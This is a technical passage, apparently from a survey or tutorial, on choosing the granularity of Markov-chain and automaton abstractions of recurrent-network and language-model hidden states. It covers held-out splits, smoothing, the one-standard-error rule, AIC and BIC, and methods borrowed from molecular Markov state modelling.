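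With many traces, the result depends on whether the analyst shuffles within each trace or across all of them. Suppose half the traces choose A with probability 0.9 at every step and the other half with probability 0.1, regardless of the previous state. The pooled counts give A a probability of 0.82 after A and 0.18 after B, and a measured information of 0.22 nats. Shuffling across all traces would reduce this almost to zero, making the order look important. Shuffling within traces would leave it at about 0.22, which correctly shows that the information comes from the traces' different mixes of states and not from the order of states within them.

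Dependence between successive states can also be real but unrelated to what the network learned. In the fractal prediction machine described earlier, four cells identify the last two inputs and eight identify the last three. Successive states therefore have one input in common when there are four cells and two when there are eight. Even if the inputs are coin tosses, the mutual information between successive states is 0.69 nats with four cells and 1.39 with eight. More data would not reduce these values, and they would still exceed the values obtained by shuffling. Comparison with an untrained network, which Tiňo and colleagues recommend as a baseline, would show how much of the dependence comes from this overlap.

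### Labels that the last cell already gives away

An RNN classifier computes its label from the last hidden vector alone. The last cell of the abstract trace shows roughly where that vector lies, so if the cells are small, knowing the last cell is almost enough to determine the label. A Markov chain that receives the whole abstract trace can then agree with the network almost perfectly, even if the chain's transition probabilities are badly wrong.

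The sizes of some published models show that this can happen in practice. Dong and colleagues' algorithm merges two histories only if they end in the same cluster, so no state can represent two clusters. A model also needs a starting state and one state for each of the two labels, so with K clusters it has at least K + 3 states. Their film-review models with two clusters and their balanced-parentheses model with ten clusters have this minimum number of states, five and 13 respectively.

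Each cluster in these models has exactly one state, so any two inputs that end in the same cluster get the same predicted label, whatever came before. Checking whether parentheses balance requires tracking the nesting depth, which went up to 11 in this data set, so ten clusters can't represent every depth. But the network's hidden vector already encodes the depth, and the extracted model only has to assign a label based on the cluster where the input ends. Fidelity on this task rose substantially as the researchers added clusters.

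A last-cell baseline measures how much of the fidelity comes from this shortcut. It ignores transitions and gives each cell the label that the network most often assigns to training traces ending there. If the full model agrees with the network no more often than this baseline does, its transitions add nothing to label fidelity. Dong and colleagues considered three earlier extraction methods for comparison, but none was a last-cell baseline, so it is unknown how much the transitions contributed in their larger models.

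In the merged process from the second section, label fidelity would be 100% if the network's output were the name of the last cell, A or B. But the chain would still underestimate the probability of a 20-step visit to A by a factor of three.

In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) scored states and transitions separately. They trained RNNs on about 500 regular languages, with 1,000 example strings each, and trained a classifier (decoder) to recover the state of the language's smallest automaton from the hidden vector. Decoding accuracy is the share of steps at which the decoded state is correct. Transitional accuracy measures how often the automaton would move from the state decoded before an input symbol to the state decoded after it. They point out that decoding accuracy can be high even if the decoder does not preserve transitions.

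An analyst without a known automaton can cut each abstract trace off halfway and use the chain to compute the probability of each final label from there. The last cell given to the chain is then some steps before the output, so good predictions depend more on the chain's transitions.

### Scores on different scales

Perplexity is the effective number of equally likely next states, so it depends on how many states the analyst has defined. Suppose a network moves at random between two equally likely cells, so perplexity is 2. Now split each cell in half along a direction that has no effect on the network, so that vectors land in either half with equal probability. Perplexity rises to 4, although the network and the quality of the description are unchanged. Merging all the cells into one lowers perplexity to 1, the best possible value, even though the resulting chain predicts nothing.

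The grids that Song and colleagues compared differ so much in size that their ordinary perplexities would not be on a common scale.

A fair comparison has every model predict the same thing. If the fine cells subdivide the coarse ones, the analyst can add up their probabilities within each coarse cell. In the example, 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for each half, so both chains have a perplexity of 2 on the coarse cells. With a grid, the analyst can also divide each cell's probability by its volume to get a density. Cells of width 0.5 and probability 0.5 have a density of 1, as do cells of width 0.25 and probability 0.25. For partitions that don't nest, a common target such as the network's next token is simpler.

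Classification accuracy has a similar problem when the classes change. If two target classes are merged, mistaking one for the other no longer counts as an error, so accuracy can only stay the same or rise, and it reaches 100% when only one class is left.

Michalenko and colleagues wanted to know whether RNNs treat several automaton states as one. Decoders often failed to recover the automaton's exact states, and nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones. So they tried merging every pair of states, kept the merge that gave the highest decoding accuracy, and repeated this until two states were left. Because any merge makes the task easier, they also merged randomly chosen pairs as a baseline.

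Suppose a decoder for six states is right 80% of the time, and confusions between states 1 and 2 account for 12 of the remaining 20 points. Merging these two states raises accuracy to 92%. Merging a random pair would raise it to only 81.3% on average, because the 20 points of error are spread over 15 possible pairs. Only the difference between 92% and 81.3% is evidence that the network treats states 1 and 2 alike.

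The study's chosen merges clearly beat random ones on accuracy over the whole sequence of merges. Some also made intuitive sense. For example, in a language of simple e-mail addresses, two states that both read a run of letters from a to d were among the first to merge. But the search could pick the best of up to 91 pairs at its first step, while the baseline merged a random pair. If the researchers used the same strings to choose and score a merge, part of the advantage would be luck.

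### The best of many settings

The same kind of luck affects any search over granularities. If every setting is equally good and the scores have independent random errors, the best of 20 scores will be about 1.9 standard errors too high on average, and the best of 180 about 2.7.

Scores from the same test examples usually rise and fall together, which reduces the effect. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the winner's advantage is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. A search that includes many more fine settings than coarse ones is also more likely to have a fine winner by chance, which can look like evidence that finer models are better.

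Repeating the entire search with shuffled labels shows how high the best score can get by chance. Shuffling makes every setting's true AUC 0.5. With 82 positive and 82 negative examples, the standard error is about 0.045, and the best of 180 independent settings would reach about 0.62. If the search with the original labels also finds a best AUC of 0.62, that score gives no reason to believe that any setting works.

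A much higher value would show that at least some settings detect something, but the selected setting's score could still be inflated. Measuring that inflation requires examples that were not used to choose the setting.

### States created by the observer

All these checks compare one partition with another. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* raises a more basic problem, that the network may have no finite set of states. In automata theory, two states are the same if they give the same outputs for every future input. Clustering groups vectors by position instead, so it can put two nearby vectors in the same state even if they later produce different outputs from the same inputs.

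One of Kolen's examples is a number between 0 and 1 that doubles at every step, with any whole part dropped. If A, B and C are the lower, middle and upper thirds of the range, A can lead to A or B, B to A or C, and C to B or C. The trace looks random, although the rule is deterministic.

Smaller cells delay this problem but don't remove it. The distance between two nearby numbers doubles at each step, so a cell of width w spreads over the whole scale after about log₂(1/w) steps. That is 7 steps for a width of 0.01 and 20 for a width of one millionth, so using 10,000 times as many cells extends the forecast by only 13 steps.

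Kolen showed the same behavior in an RNN with three hidden units, whose output is A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. He started it from 1,000 points within a distance of 0.01. All gave the same output at first, but by step 17 they lay on both sides of the output boundary. By step 50 they had spread through the whole region the network visits. An analyst who saw only the cells would struggle to tell a small machine that moves at random from a large deterministic one.

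This is a stronger objection to deterministic automata than to Markov chains. Suppose the starting number in the doubling example is uniformly random. A three-state chain that gives each possible move a probability of one half then gives the exact probability of every sequence of cells, even though its current state does not determine the next one. Kolen also accepted that the network's internal dynamics may not matter to an engineer who extracts an automaton and then discards the network.

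Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, argued that the observer affects the complexity class of a system's description as well as its number of states. They considered a point moving around a circle at constant speed. An observer checks it at regular intervals and writes r if it is in the right half and l if it is in the left half. Each rotation gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. The sequences from points with many different speeds form a context-free language, which no finite automaton can recognise because the runs can be arbitrarily long. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, each rotation gives three runs of nearly equal length. The language is then context-sensitive, which is a more complex class, although the points move as before.

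Kolen and Pollack consider it trivial to increase the number of apparent states, since even a rock has a vast number at the atomic level. Their examples show that the number of states and the type of grammar depend on the measurement as well as the system, but not that every partition is equally good. The analyst doesn't choose the network's labels or tokens, and some partitions predict them better than others on new data.

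### When a network must have discrete states

Some networks do have a definite set of states. *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* (Casey, 1996) proves that an RNN that performs a finite-state computation must organise its hidden space to mimic the states of the smallest deterministic automaton for that computation. The paper presents this as a theoretical basis for extracting automata from networks.

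*DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a text on discrete-time recurrent networks, explains the result in terms of regions of the hidden space. If the computation is robust, each automaton state corresponds to a closed region, and the regions do not overlap. Each region has an interior, so it is larger than a single point or a thin surface. A network started anywhere in a region gives the same outputs as the automaton started in the matching state. This agrees with the definition Kolen wanted extraction methods to respect, since both define states by future outputs instead of distance.

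For such a network, an input symbol must take every vector in one region into the same next region. An analyst can test a partition for this by starting the network from many vectors in one cell, feeding it the same symbol each time, and checking which cells the resulting vectors fall in. If they fall in several cells, the partition's boundaries may be in the wrong places, or the network may not have such regions. Casey's theorem guarantees that a robust network has these regions, but k-means may not find them.

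The theorem also bears on the merged states that Michalenko and colleagues found, because any two states of a smallest automaton lead to different answers for at least one continuation of the input. A network that represented both as the same state would get at least one such continuation wrong. The merges could therefore reflect imperfect learning, or the decoders may have failed to separate hidden vectors that do differ between states. In the 2023 study of RNN hidden vectors, which used 50 times as many training strings per language, logistic regression separated the states perfectly in most networks.

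The meaning of "robust" matters here because the separate regions can be reliable over long inputs only if the noise is bounded. Casey's original article included a corollary that RNNs with noise in their hidden states can perform only finite-state computations, if they perform algorithmic computations at all. *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (Casey, 1998) corrected a technical error in the proof. But Maass and Sontag, in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions*, showed that there are many regular languages that networks with such noise can't recognise. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it can occasionally push a vector out of any region. If this happened with a probability of 0.001 per step, there would be a 63% chance of at least one error in 1,000 steps.

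Networks can also perform useful tasks without being finite automata. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe RNNs that learned to use the movement of their activations through the hidden space to predict context-free and context-sensitive languages. Casey's theorem does not give a correct number of states for these networks or for language models trained on ordinary text.

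One way to tell the two situations apart is to refine the partition, merge cells with the same future behavior, and count the cells that remain. In a network that robustly computes a finite automaton, the count should level off at the number of states in the smallest equivalent automaton, as it did in the 2023 study when a clustering separated the states perfectly. In a network like Kolen's, it should keep growing. The merging step has to allow for sampling error, because chance differences between cells would also make the count grow.

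*Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, by Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, takes a related approach to a network trained to predict language. Its algorithm builds a finite-state description from the network's functional behavior, without using the network's weights or the arrangement of its connections.

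## Choosing granularity on held-out traces

To guard against the false gains described above, an analyst who chooses K and r by their scores needs held-out traces and the same target for every candidate.

### A three-way split

1. Divide the prompts at random into three parts, for example 60%, 20% and 20%. All traces from the same prompt go into the same part.
2. For each candidate combination of settings, fit the PCA projection, the clusters and the transition counts on the first part.
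3. Pass the vectors of the second part through these projections and clusters without refitting anything, score each candidate, and choose K and r.
4. Score the chosen model once on the third part and report the result, whatever it is.

Splitting by token instead would make the test far too easy. Neighbouring steps of a trace come from almost the same text, so most test steps would have training steps on either side. A very fine partition could give that stretch of text its own cells and use them to predict the held-out step, but this would not help on a new prompt. Splitting several answers to one prompt between training and test causes a milder version of the same problem.

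The third part is necessary because searching over many settings inflates the best score on the second part. *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (2024) describes this problem as worse with little data. If the analyst changes the settings after seeing the score on the third part, that part is also being used to choose settings, and its score can be inflated in the same way.

With few traces, cross-validation makes better use of the first two parts. The analyst divides their traces into five groups (folds), fits on four, scores on the fifth, and repeats until every fold has been scored. The analyst must refit the projection and clusters each time. After fixing the settings and recording the final score, the analyst can refit the model on all the data. *Markov state modelling reveals heterogeneous drug-inhibition mechanism of Calmodulin*, a study of a protein, describes choosing 200 clusters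 by five-fold cross-validation and then building the final model from all simulations.

### Clustering before the split

Clustering all the vectors before splitting the traces can bias the held-out score, even though clustering doesn't use labels. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, show that the bias from such label-free steps can be substantial, although a leading statistics textbook they quote considers the steps safe.

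One of their examples resembles clustering. Each data point belongs to one of several equally common categories, and the task is to predict a number that depends on the category. Before splitting the data, the analyst merges all categories that appear only once into a "rare" class, for which the prediction is always zero. With 20 categories, 20 training points, one held-out point and no noise, the held-out point's category is rare only if no training point belongs to it, because the held-out point itself counts towards the category's total. The probability of this is 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. For a new point that wasn't used in the merging, the probability of belonging to a rare category is 0.72. The expected squared error equals the probability in each case, so the held-out error is half the true error.

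Including held-out vectors in k-means moves the cluster centres towards them. Suppose that four training vectors and one held-out vector share a cluster, and that their positions along some axis vary independently with variance σ². If the centre is the mean of the four training vectors, the expected squared distance from it to the held-out vector along that axis is 1.25σ². If it is the mean of all five, the expected squared distance is 0.8σ², or 36% less. With 1,000 training vectors in the cluster, the difference would be only 0.2%, so this leak favours models with many small clusters.

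The bias can also raise the held-out error. An unusual held-out vector may get its own cluster, which then has no training transitions into or out of it. In one of Moscovich and Rosset's simulations, selecting features on all the data raised the held-out error so much that a useful model looked worse than always predicting zero.

The bias usually shrinks as the data grow, so it may be negligible with hundreds of thousands of vectors, but this isn't guaranteed. Moscovich and Rosset found the practice in seven of 20 articles in *Science* that used cross-validated predictions. *A Markov State-based Quantitative Kinetic Model of Sodium Release from the Dopamine Transporter* describes computing the projection and the clusters from all simulations before dividing the data for testing. Fitting both on the training data alone avoids the problem but takes some computing time.

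### Targets that do not change with K

The simplest common target is the network's next output. For each cell, the analyst counts how often each output followed it in the training traces. The score is the average log loss on held-out outputs. A language model gives a probability for every next token, so the analyst can average the loss over these probabilities instead of using only the sampled token.

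Predicting the current output tests the partition but not the transitions, as does predicting a label that can be read from the last cell. Predicting a later output tests both. Suppose a chain in state A stays there with probability 0.4 and moves to B with probability 0.6, and the network outputs "yes" on 90% of visits to A and 20% of visits to B. Starting from A, the probability of "yes" one step later is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. A chain with any other number of states can predict the same event.

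HMMs fitted to the same symbols predict the same target, because adding unseen states doesn't change the symbols. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) uses an HMM to model how the reliability of language models changes over successive interactions. It chooses the number of unseen states by testing how well the model predicts later data from earlier data, which suits records that arrive in order. When reliability depends on the past, it settles on three states, which it describes as a compromise between prediction and simplicity, not as the true number. But if the symbols are clusters, as in the work of Song and colleagues, changing the number of clusters still changes the target.

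An analyst who plans to use a model checker can score the probability that it will report. For each held-out trace, the chain computes the probability of, say, a harmful answer within the next 20 steps, and the analyst records whether one occurred. The Brier score is the average squared difference between these probabilities and the outcomes, coded as 1 or 0. If the true probability is p and the chain gives q, the expected score is

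p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the same for every chain, so the ranking depends only on the second. The drawback is that a trace of hundreds of steps may supply only one outcome.

The third target is the next hidden vector itself. If cₜ is the cell at step t and sₜ₊₁ is the next vector, the score for one step is

log P(cₜ, cₜ₊₁) + log f(sₜ₊₁ | cₜ₊₁)

where P is the transition probability and f is the density of vectors within the destination cell. Higher scores are better. For a longer history, the last r cells replace cₜ. Finer cells usually lower the first term, because there are more possible destinations, and raise the second, because each cell concentrates its probability in a smaller space. The two changes cancel if a split is pointless, as in the earlier example with cells of different widths.

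With a grid, f can be one divided by the cell's volume. With k-means, the analyst can fit a Gaussian to the training vectors in each cluster. A cluster with only one vector would have zero variance and infinite density, so the variances need a lower limit. Each Gaussian also extends beyond its own cluster. To count all of its probability, the analyst can add P(cₜ, j) × fⱼ(sₜ₊₁) over every cluster j and take the logarithm of the sum.

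Candidates can be compared on this score only if they use the same coordinates. Multiplying one coordinate by ten lowers the log density by 2.3 nats, and keeping a different number of PCA dimensions also changes the scale, though less obviously. McGibbon and Pande (2015), in *Variational cross-validation of slow dynamical modes in molecular kinetics*, raise this objection to likelihood-based methods, including the earlier one in *Statistical model selection for Markov models of biomolecular dynamics* (2014). We can therefore use the density score to choose K and r for a given projection, but we need one of the other targets to choose the projection.

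### Transitions missing from the training data

Additive smoothing prevents the infinite log loss that a single unseen transition would otherwise cause. It generalises Laplace smoothing by adding a constant α, instead of one, to every count. The estimate becomes

P(i, j) = (c(i, j) + α) / (c(i) + αK)

Take a chain with four states and a row with the counts 6, 3, 1 and 0:

| α | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 | To state 4 | Log loss if state 4 occurs |
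|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.01 | 0.599 | 0.300 | 0.101 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.568 | 0.295 | 0.114 | 0.023 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 2.6 |

Laplace smoothing with α = 1 adds K imaginary observations to every row, which can easily outnumber the real ones. In *LiveCoMS Roundtable* (Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a collection of separately written views on Markov models of molecules, Bowman's group prefers α = 1/K, which adds only one per row, however many states there are.

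The choice of α can determine which K wins. Suppose that a hidden number moves forward by 0.01 at every step and returns to 0 when it reaches 1. The training trace goes round once, giving 100 transitions, and a grid divides the scale into K equal cells. With ten cells, for example, each row records nine moves within the cell and one to the next cell. The table shows the average density score on new traces of the same kind:

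| States K | Observations per row | Score with α = 1 | Score with α = 1/K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 1.27 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.45 | 1.90 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.20 | 2.33 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.65 | 2.83 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.68 | 3.92 |

The selected number of states is ten with Laplace smoothing and 100 with the weaker smoothing. This process is perfectly regular, so a single observation reliably predicts the next move. In a more random process, weak smoothing would give overconfident predictions, and stronger smoothing could do better. The analyst should therefore choose α on the second part too, separately for each K.

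Smoothing can also distort a safety estimate. Suppose a chain has 1,000 states, one of which represents failure, and each of the others has 100 recorded departures, none to failure. With α = 1, the chain moves to failure with probability 1/1,100 at each step, so the probability of failure within 100 steps is almost 9%. With α = 1/K and the same data, that probability is about 0.1%. Anyone reporting a model-checking result should therefore state the smoothing used and show how much the result depends on it.

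### The one-standard-error rule

Held-out scores are estimates, so the lowest loss may be lower than its neighbours only by chance. A common response is to choose the smallest model whose loss is within one standard error of the lowest. Breiman and co-authors applied this rule to regression trees in 1984 and, according to *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022), found that it made the trees less unstable.

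These are invented scores for five chains with r = 1:

| States | Mean held-out loss | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.52 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 1.41 | 0.03 |
| 32 | 1.36 | 0.03 |
| 64 | 1.34 | 0.03 |
| 128 | 1.38 | 0.03 |

The best loss is 1.34, so the limit is 1.37. The smallest model with a loss below that limit has 32 states. To get the standard error, the analyst computes the average loss for each prompt and divides the standard deviation of these averages by the square root of the number of prompts. Treating every token as an independent observation would make the standard error too small.

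The rule selected regression models half the size of those with the lowest error in a simulation in *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019). However, one standard error is only a convention. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) compares it to the equally conventional 5% level in hypothesis testing.

A more serious weakness is that the rule does not account for all candidates being scored on the same traces. Some traces are hard for every chain, which increases the standard error of each score but does little to show which chain is better. Suppose the analyst divides the prompts into five groups, and the 32-state chain's loss exceeds the 64-state chain's by 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 nats. The average difference is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.003, so the 64-state chain is consistently better, although the original rule chose 32 states. The analyst then has to decide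 whether a 0.02-nat improvement justifies doubling the number of states.

*Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) found this problem when choosing how many resonances, or peaks, to fit to nuclear data. The original rule chose far too few, while a modified rule that accounts for the shared data came close to the true number. *Identifying and Fitting Eclipse Maps of Exoplanets with Cross-Validation* (2024) also uses the standard error of the difference, and prefers the simpler model when the difference is smaller than one standard error. It cautions against treating the result as an exact significance level. An exact level is even harder to get with cross-validation because the folds share training data. *Cross-validation* (2021) cites a proof that a single run cannot give an unbiased estimate of the standard error.

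With two settings to choose, the analyst also has to define "smallest". Models could reasonably be ordered by the number of free probabilities, which grows with both K and r, or by the number of states a reader has to understand. *Correlated Random Coefficient Distributions in Linear Panel Models* (2026) specifies which of its two settings takes priority in a similar choice. Fixing the order before seeing any scores prevents the analyst from choosing the order that favours a preferred model.

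### Repeating the clustering over random seeds

K-means and Baum-Welch start from random values, so a difference between one run with 32 states and one with 64 could come from those values rather than the number of states, as repeated runs by Wei and colleagues showed.

The simplest solution is to run each candidate with perhaps ten seeds and compare the average scores. *A sticky Poisson Hidden Markov Model for solving the problem of over-segmentation* does this for HMMs with 2 to 20 states fitted to brain recordings, averaging the held-out likelihood over five folds and many starting guesses. One of its three selection rules is a version of the one-standard-error rule that uses standard deviations.

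An analyst can instead keep only the best run for each K. *Identification of disease states associated with coagulopathy in trauma* fits HMMs with three to eight states, using 50 seeds for each size, and keeps the lowest BIC. For k-means, the equivalent is to keep the run with the smallest sum of squared distances on the training vectors. Picking the seed with the best held-out score is riskier because the best score is more inflated when there are more candidates, and ten sizes with ten seeds each make 100. Extra seeds also don't reduce the uncertainty from having few held-out traces.

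The same runs show whether a model-checking result is stable. If one seed gives a failure probability of 0.01 and another gives 0.05, neither chain is adequate evidence that the true probability is below 0.03, even if the two chains have the same average loss.

### The precedent from molecular simulation

Chemists have worked on this problem for over two decades. A protein simulation produces a long sequence of atom positions. Researchers cluster these positions and count transitions between clusters, as analysts do with hidden vectors. They call the resulting chain a Markov state model and disagree about how many states it should have.

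McGibbon and Pande score a model by how well it identifies the slowest changes in the molecule. A transition matrix has eigenvectors, each of which assigns a number to every state, and an eigenvalue λ for each eigenvector. In a protein that folds slowly, one eigenvector might give positive numbers to folded states and negative ones to unfolded states. The eigenvalue is the factor by which such a contrast shrinks over one time interval, so a value near 1 means slow change. The procedure is:

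1. Divide the simulations into five folds, keeping each simulation whole.
2. Build the clusters and the transition matrix from four folds, and compute the m eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.
3. Assign the positions in the fifth fold to the same clusters, and measure how well the numbers from the training eigenvectors persist over the chosen interval.
4. Average the score over the five folds, repeat for other settings, and choose the setting with the highest average.

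The score, called the generalized matrix Rayleigh quotient, is

R = Tr[AᵀCA (AᵀSA)⁻¹]

The columns of A are the training eigenvectors. C gives how often each pair of states occurs one interval apart in the held-out data, and the diagonal of S gives the share of time spent in each state. Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With two eigenvectors, the first is constant and contributes 1 to the score. The second contributes the correlation between its values at the start and end of an interval. For example, if the second eigenvector assigns +1 to half of the held-out steps and −1 to the other half, and the sign changes over 5% of intervals, the correlation is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and the score is 1.90.

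The sum of the m largest eigenvalues of the real process is the highest score any set of states can reach with unlimited data. When data is limited, a fine-grained model can exceed this maximum on its training set because it fits chance pauses as if they were slow processes.

McGibbon and Pande demonstrated this with a simulated particle that moves between two wells, a system for which they could compute the correct score. They ran ten simulations of 100,000 steps, saved every hundredth position, and divided the range into equal intervals to serve as states. The data contained about 94 crossings between the wells. The training score kept rising as they added states and, above 200 states, exceeded the correct value. The held-out score peaked at 61 states and then fell.

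They found a similar pattern in models built from 27 simulations of octaalanine, a small peptide. The models had 10 to 500 states and used eight combinations of clustering method and distance measure. Training scores rose as the number of states grew, while held-out scores tended to peak at a moderate number. K-means clustering on the peptide's backbone angles did best, with 50 to 200 states. K-centers clustering did badly, probably because it picks outliers as cluster centres. *Optimized parameter selection reveals trends in Markov state models for protein folding* (2016) later applied the same theory to twelve proteins.

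Unlike the density score, this score can compare different projections as well as different numbers of states. But the theorem assumes a reversible process, one that looks statistically the same when run backwards, and generated text isn't reversible. *Markov State Models* (Arbon, Zhu and Mey, 2024) describes VAMP, a later family of scores that also covers irreversible processes and ones that have not settled into long-run behaviour.

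Arbon and colleagues also tested whether such scores can choose a model automatically. They fitted over 280,000 models to simulations of two small proteins and found that different settings can make the score measure different processes. For one protein, an automated search more than doubled the timescale of the slowest process, but the model it chose described a change between two misfolded shapes, while the earlier best model described folding. They recommend using scores only as a guide and inspecting what each model represents.

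They also advise against cross-validating the VAMP score for reversible models, because eigenvectors estimated from one part of the data are not consistent with the counts from another. They suggest instead resampling the data many times, fitting a matrix to each resample, and computing the score from that matrix's eigenvalues. Each model is scored on the data it was fitted to, so this doesn't clearly protect against the overfitting that McGibbon and Pande observed.

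A slow process may also have little to do with the event an analyst wants to check. In Rosta and Fadhluddin's roundtable example, adjusting a chain to speed up its slowest process made overall relaxation 1,308 times faster but slightly slowed one chosen transition. A reachability query concerns a chosen event like that transition, so the event's frequency is a better target than slowness.

*Deep Generative Markov State Models with Experimental Restraints* (2026) proposes choosing the number of states after fitting a fine model, by finding a large gap between successive eigenvalues and merging states accordingly. If the eigenvalues were 1, 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and lower, the gap after the third would suggest three states. The fine model still needs enough data to estimate its eigenvalues, so held-out testing remains necessary at that stage. Zuckerman and colleagues report no consensus on the best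 approach. Bowman, for example, uses thousands to tens of thousands of states for numerical predictions and tens for interpretation.

### New kinds of input and rare states

A random split gives the held-out traces the same mix of prompts as the training traces, so the score doesn't measure how well the Markov model would predict traces from a different mix. A new mix can change the transition probabilities even if the network stays the same. As Zuckerman explains in the roundtable, the probability of moving from one cell to another depends on how the data are distributed inside the starting cell. In the merged three-state process, the probability of leaving A would rise from 0.18 to 0.50 if new inputs made states 1 and 2 equally common. Smaller cells reduce this risk because they contain less variety. An analyst can test for it by holding out an entire topic, language or data set instead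 of a random sample of prompts.

Average loss can also hide errors in the states that matter most for safety. Suppose one state accounts for 0.1% of steps and the network fails after half of the visits to it, but the chain gives a failure probability of 0.05. This error adds 0.83 nats of log loss per visit but raises the average over all steps by only 0.0008 nats. A small improvement in predicting ordinary text would outweigh this increase, so selecting by average loss could favor a chain that understates the risk tenfold.

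The analyst should therefore also report the loss for visits to such states separately and compare the predicted failure rate with the observed one. Both require many traces. If 1% of traces end in failure, a held-out set of 300 has a 5% chance of containing no failures. Dinner and Weare, also in the roundtable, describe a molecular simulation method that can concentrate short runs where the outcome is undecided. For a language model, an analyst could similarly generate many continuations from contexts that led to the rare state. The analyst could use these extra traces to estimate what happens after the state, but would need the original sample to estimate how often ordinary prompts reach it.

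## Choosing granularity with information criteria

Held-out testing leaves fewer traces for the transition counts, and cross-validation requires fitting every candidate several times. An information criterion needs only one fit per candidate, on all the traces, and corrects the score with a penalty for the number of free parameters.

### AIC and BIC

The fit of a Markov chain is its log-likelihood, ln L, which is the sum of the log probabilities that the chain assigns to the observed transitions. An order-r chain over K states has p = Kʳ(K − 1) free probabilities. Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, define the two most common criteria as

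AIC = −2 ln L + 2p

BIC = −2 ln L + p ln n

Lower AIC and BIC values are better. Each extra parameter must raise the log-likelihood by at least one nat under AIC and ½ ln n nats under BIC, where n is the number of transitions. The BIC threshold is 3.8 nats with 2,000 transitions and 5.8 with 100,000.

AIC is designed for accurate prediction. With enough data, the fit to the training traces exceeds the expected fit to new traces by about p nats. Half of this gap is the estimation error derived in the second section. The other half arises because the estimated probabilities fit the training traces better than the true probabilities would. Subtracting p from ln L therefore estimates how well the chain would fit a new sample of the same size.

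BIC is meant to select the model most likely to be true. *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) explains that BIC comes from the model evidence, which is the probability of the data averaged over all the parameter values the model allows. A large model usually has many parameter values that fit badly, and these lower the average. The p ln n term in BIC approximates this effect.

### An example in which they disagree

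Suppose an analyst has four clusters and 2,000 transitions and wants to know whether each state should record one step of history or two.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Free probabilities | 12 | 48 |
| Log-likelihood | −2,400 | −2,340 |
| AIC | 4,824 | 4,776 |
| BIC | 4,891 | 5,045 |

The second step of history raises the log-likelihood by 60 nats and adds 36 parameters. This gain is enough for AIC, which requires 36 nats, but not for BIC, which requires about 137.

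A likelihood-ratio test can show whether the gain is due to chance. Its statistic is twice the gain, or 120. If one step of history were enough, the statistic would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with 36 degrees of freedom, according to the formula in *Markov Chain Order estimation with Conditional Mutual Information* (2013). It would then average 36 and exceed 120 less than once in ten billion samples. The extra memory is therefore real, even though BIC is lower for the chain without it.

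The gain is also small. AIC implies 60 − 36 = 24 nats on 2,000 new transitions, or 0.012 nats each, which would lower perplexity by about 1.2%. Per transition, order 2 removes about 0.021 nats of approximation error but adds 0.009 nats of estimation error. If the approximation error stays the same as the data grow, BIC will also be lower for order 2 once there are about 6,700 transitions.

The choice of order depends on the purpose. An order-2 chain is better for predicting transitions. For a diagram, order 1 is defensible, but the analyst shouldn't claim that the process has no memory. To check a particular probability, the analyst can compute it from both chains. The choice of order hardly matters if the results agree, and if they don't, held-out traces can show which is closer.

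A variable-length chain may resolve the disagreement between the two criteria. Adding a second step of history after only one of the four states takes 9 extra parameters, which BIC favours only if the log-likelihood rises by more than 34 nats. If that state accounts for 50 nats of the 60-nat gain, both criteria favour extending its history.

All candidates must be scored on the same transitions. An order-2 chain cannot predict the first transition of a trace because it needs two earlier states. If the 2,000 transitions come from 200 traces, leaving out those first transitions removes 200 terms from the chain's log-likelihood. At 1.2 nats each, that would falsely raise the log-likelihood by 240 nats relative to order 1. The analyst should leave out the same transitions for order 1.

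### Different numbers of states

The comparison above works because both chains predict the same sequence of cluster names. Changing K changes that sequence, so AIC and BIC have the same problem as perplexity. A one-state chain always gets the best possible value, which is 0 for both criteria.

To compare values of K, the analyst can score the original positions of the vectors instead. In the table's example, a hidden number between 0 and 1 stays in the same half of the scale with probability 0.9 at each step and is equally likely to be anywhere within the half it occupies. Each position is scored using its cell's probability divided by the cell's width. The results are for 1,000 transitions and leave out chance gains of a few nats.

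| Cells | Free probabilities | AIC, cell names | Log-likelihood of positions | AIC, positions | BIC, positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 654 | 368 | −732 | −722 |
| 4 | 12 | 2,060 | 368 | −712 | −653 |

The useless one-cell model scores best when the information criterion is computed on cell names, but the two-cell model scores best when it is computed on positions. A four-cell model fits the positions no better than the two-cell model, so the penalty for its extra parameters gives it a worse score.

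*Perspective* (2014), an overview of Markov models of molecules, reports that recent work has made progress on balancing approximation and estimation error by defining a likelihood for comparing models. *Statistical model selection for Markov models of biomolecular dynamics*, from the same year, is an example of this approach. All candidate models must still use the same projection, as with the density score in the previous section.

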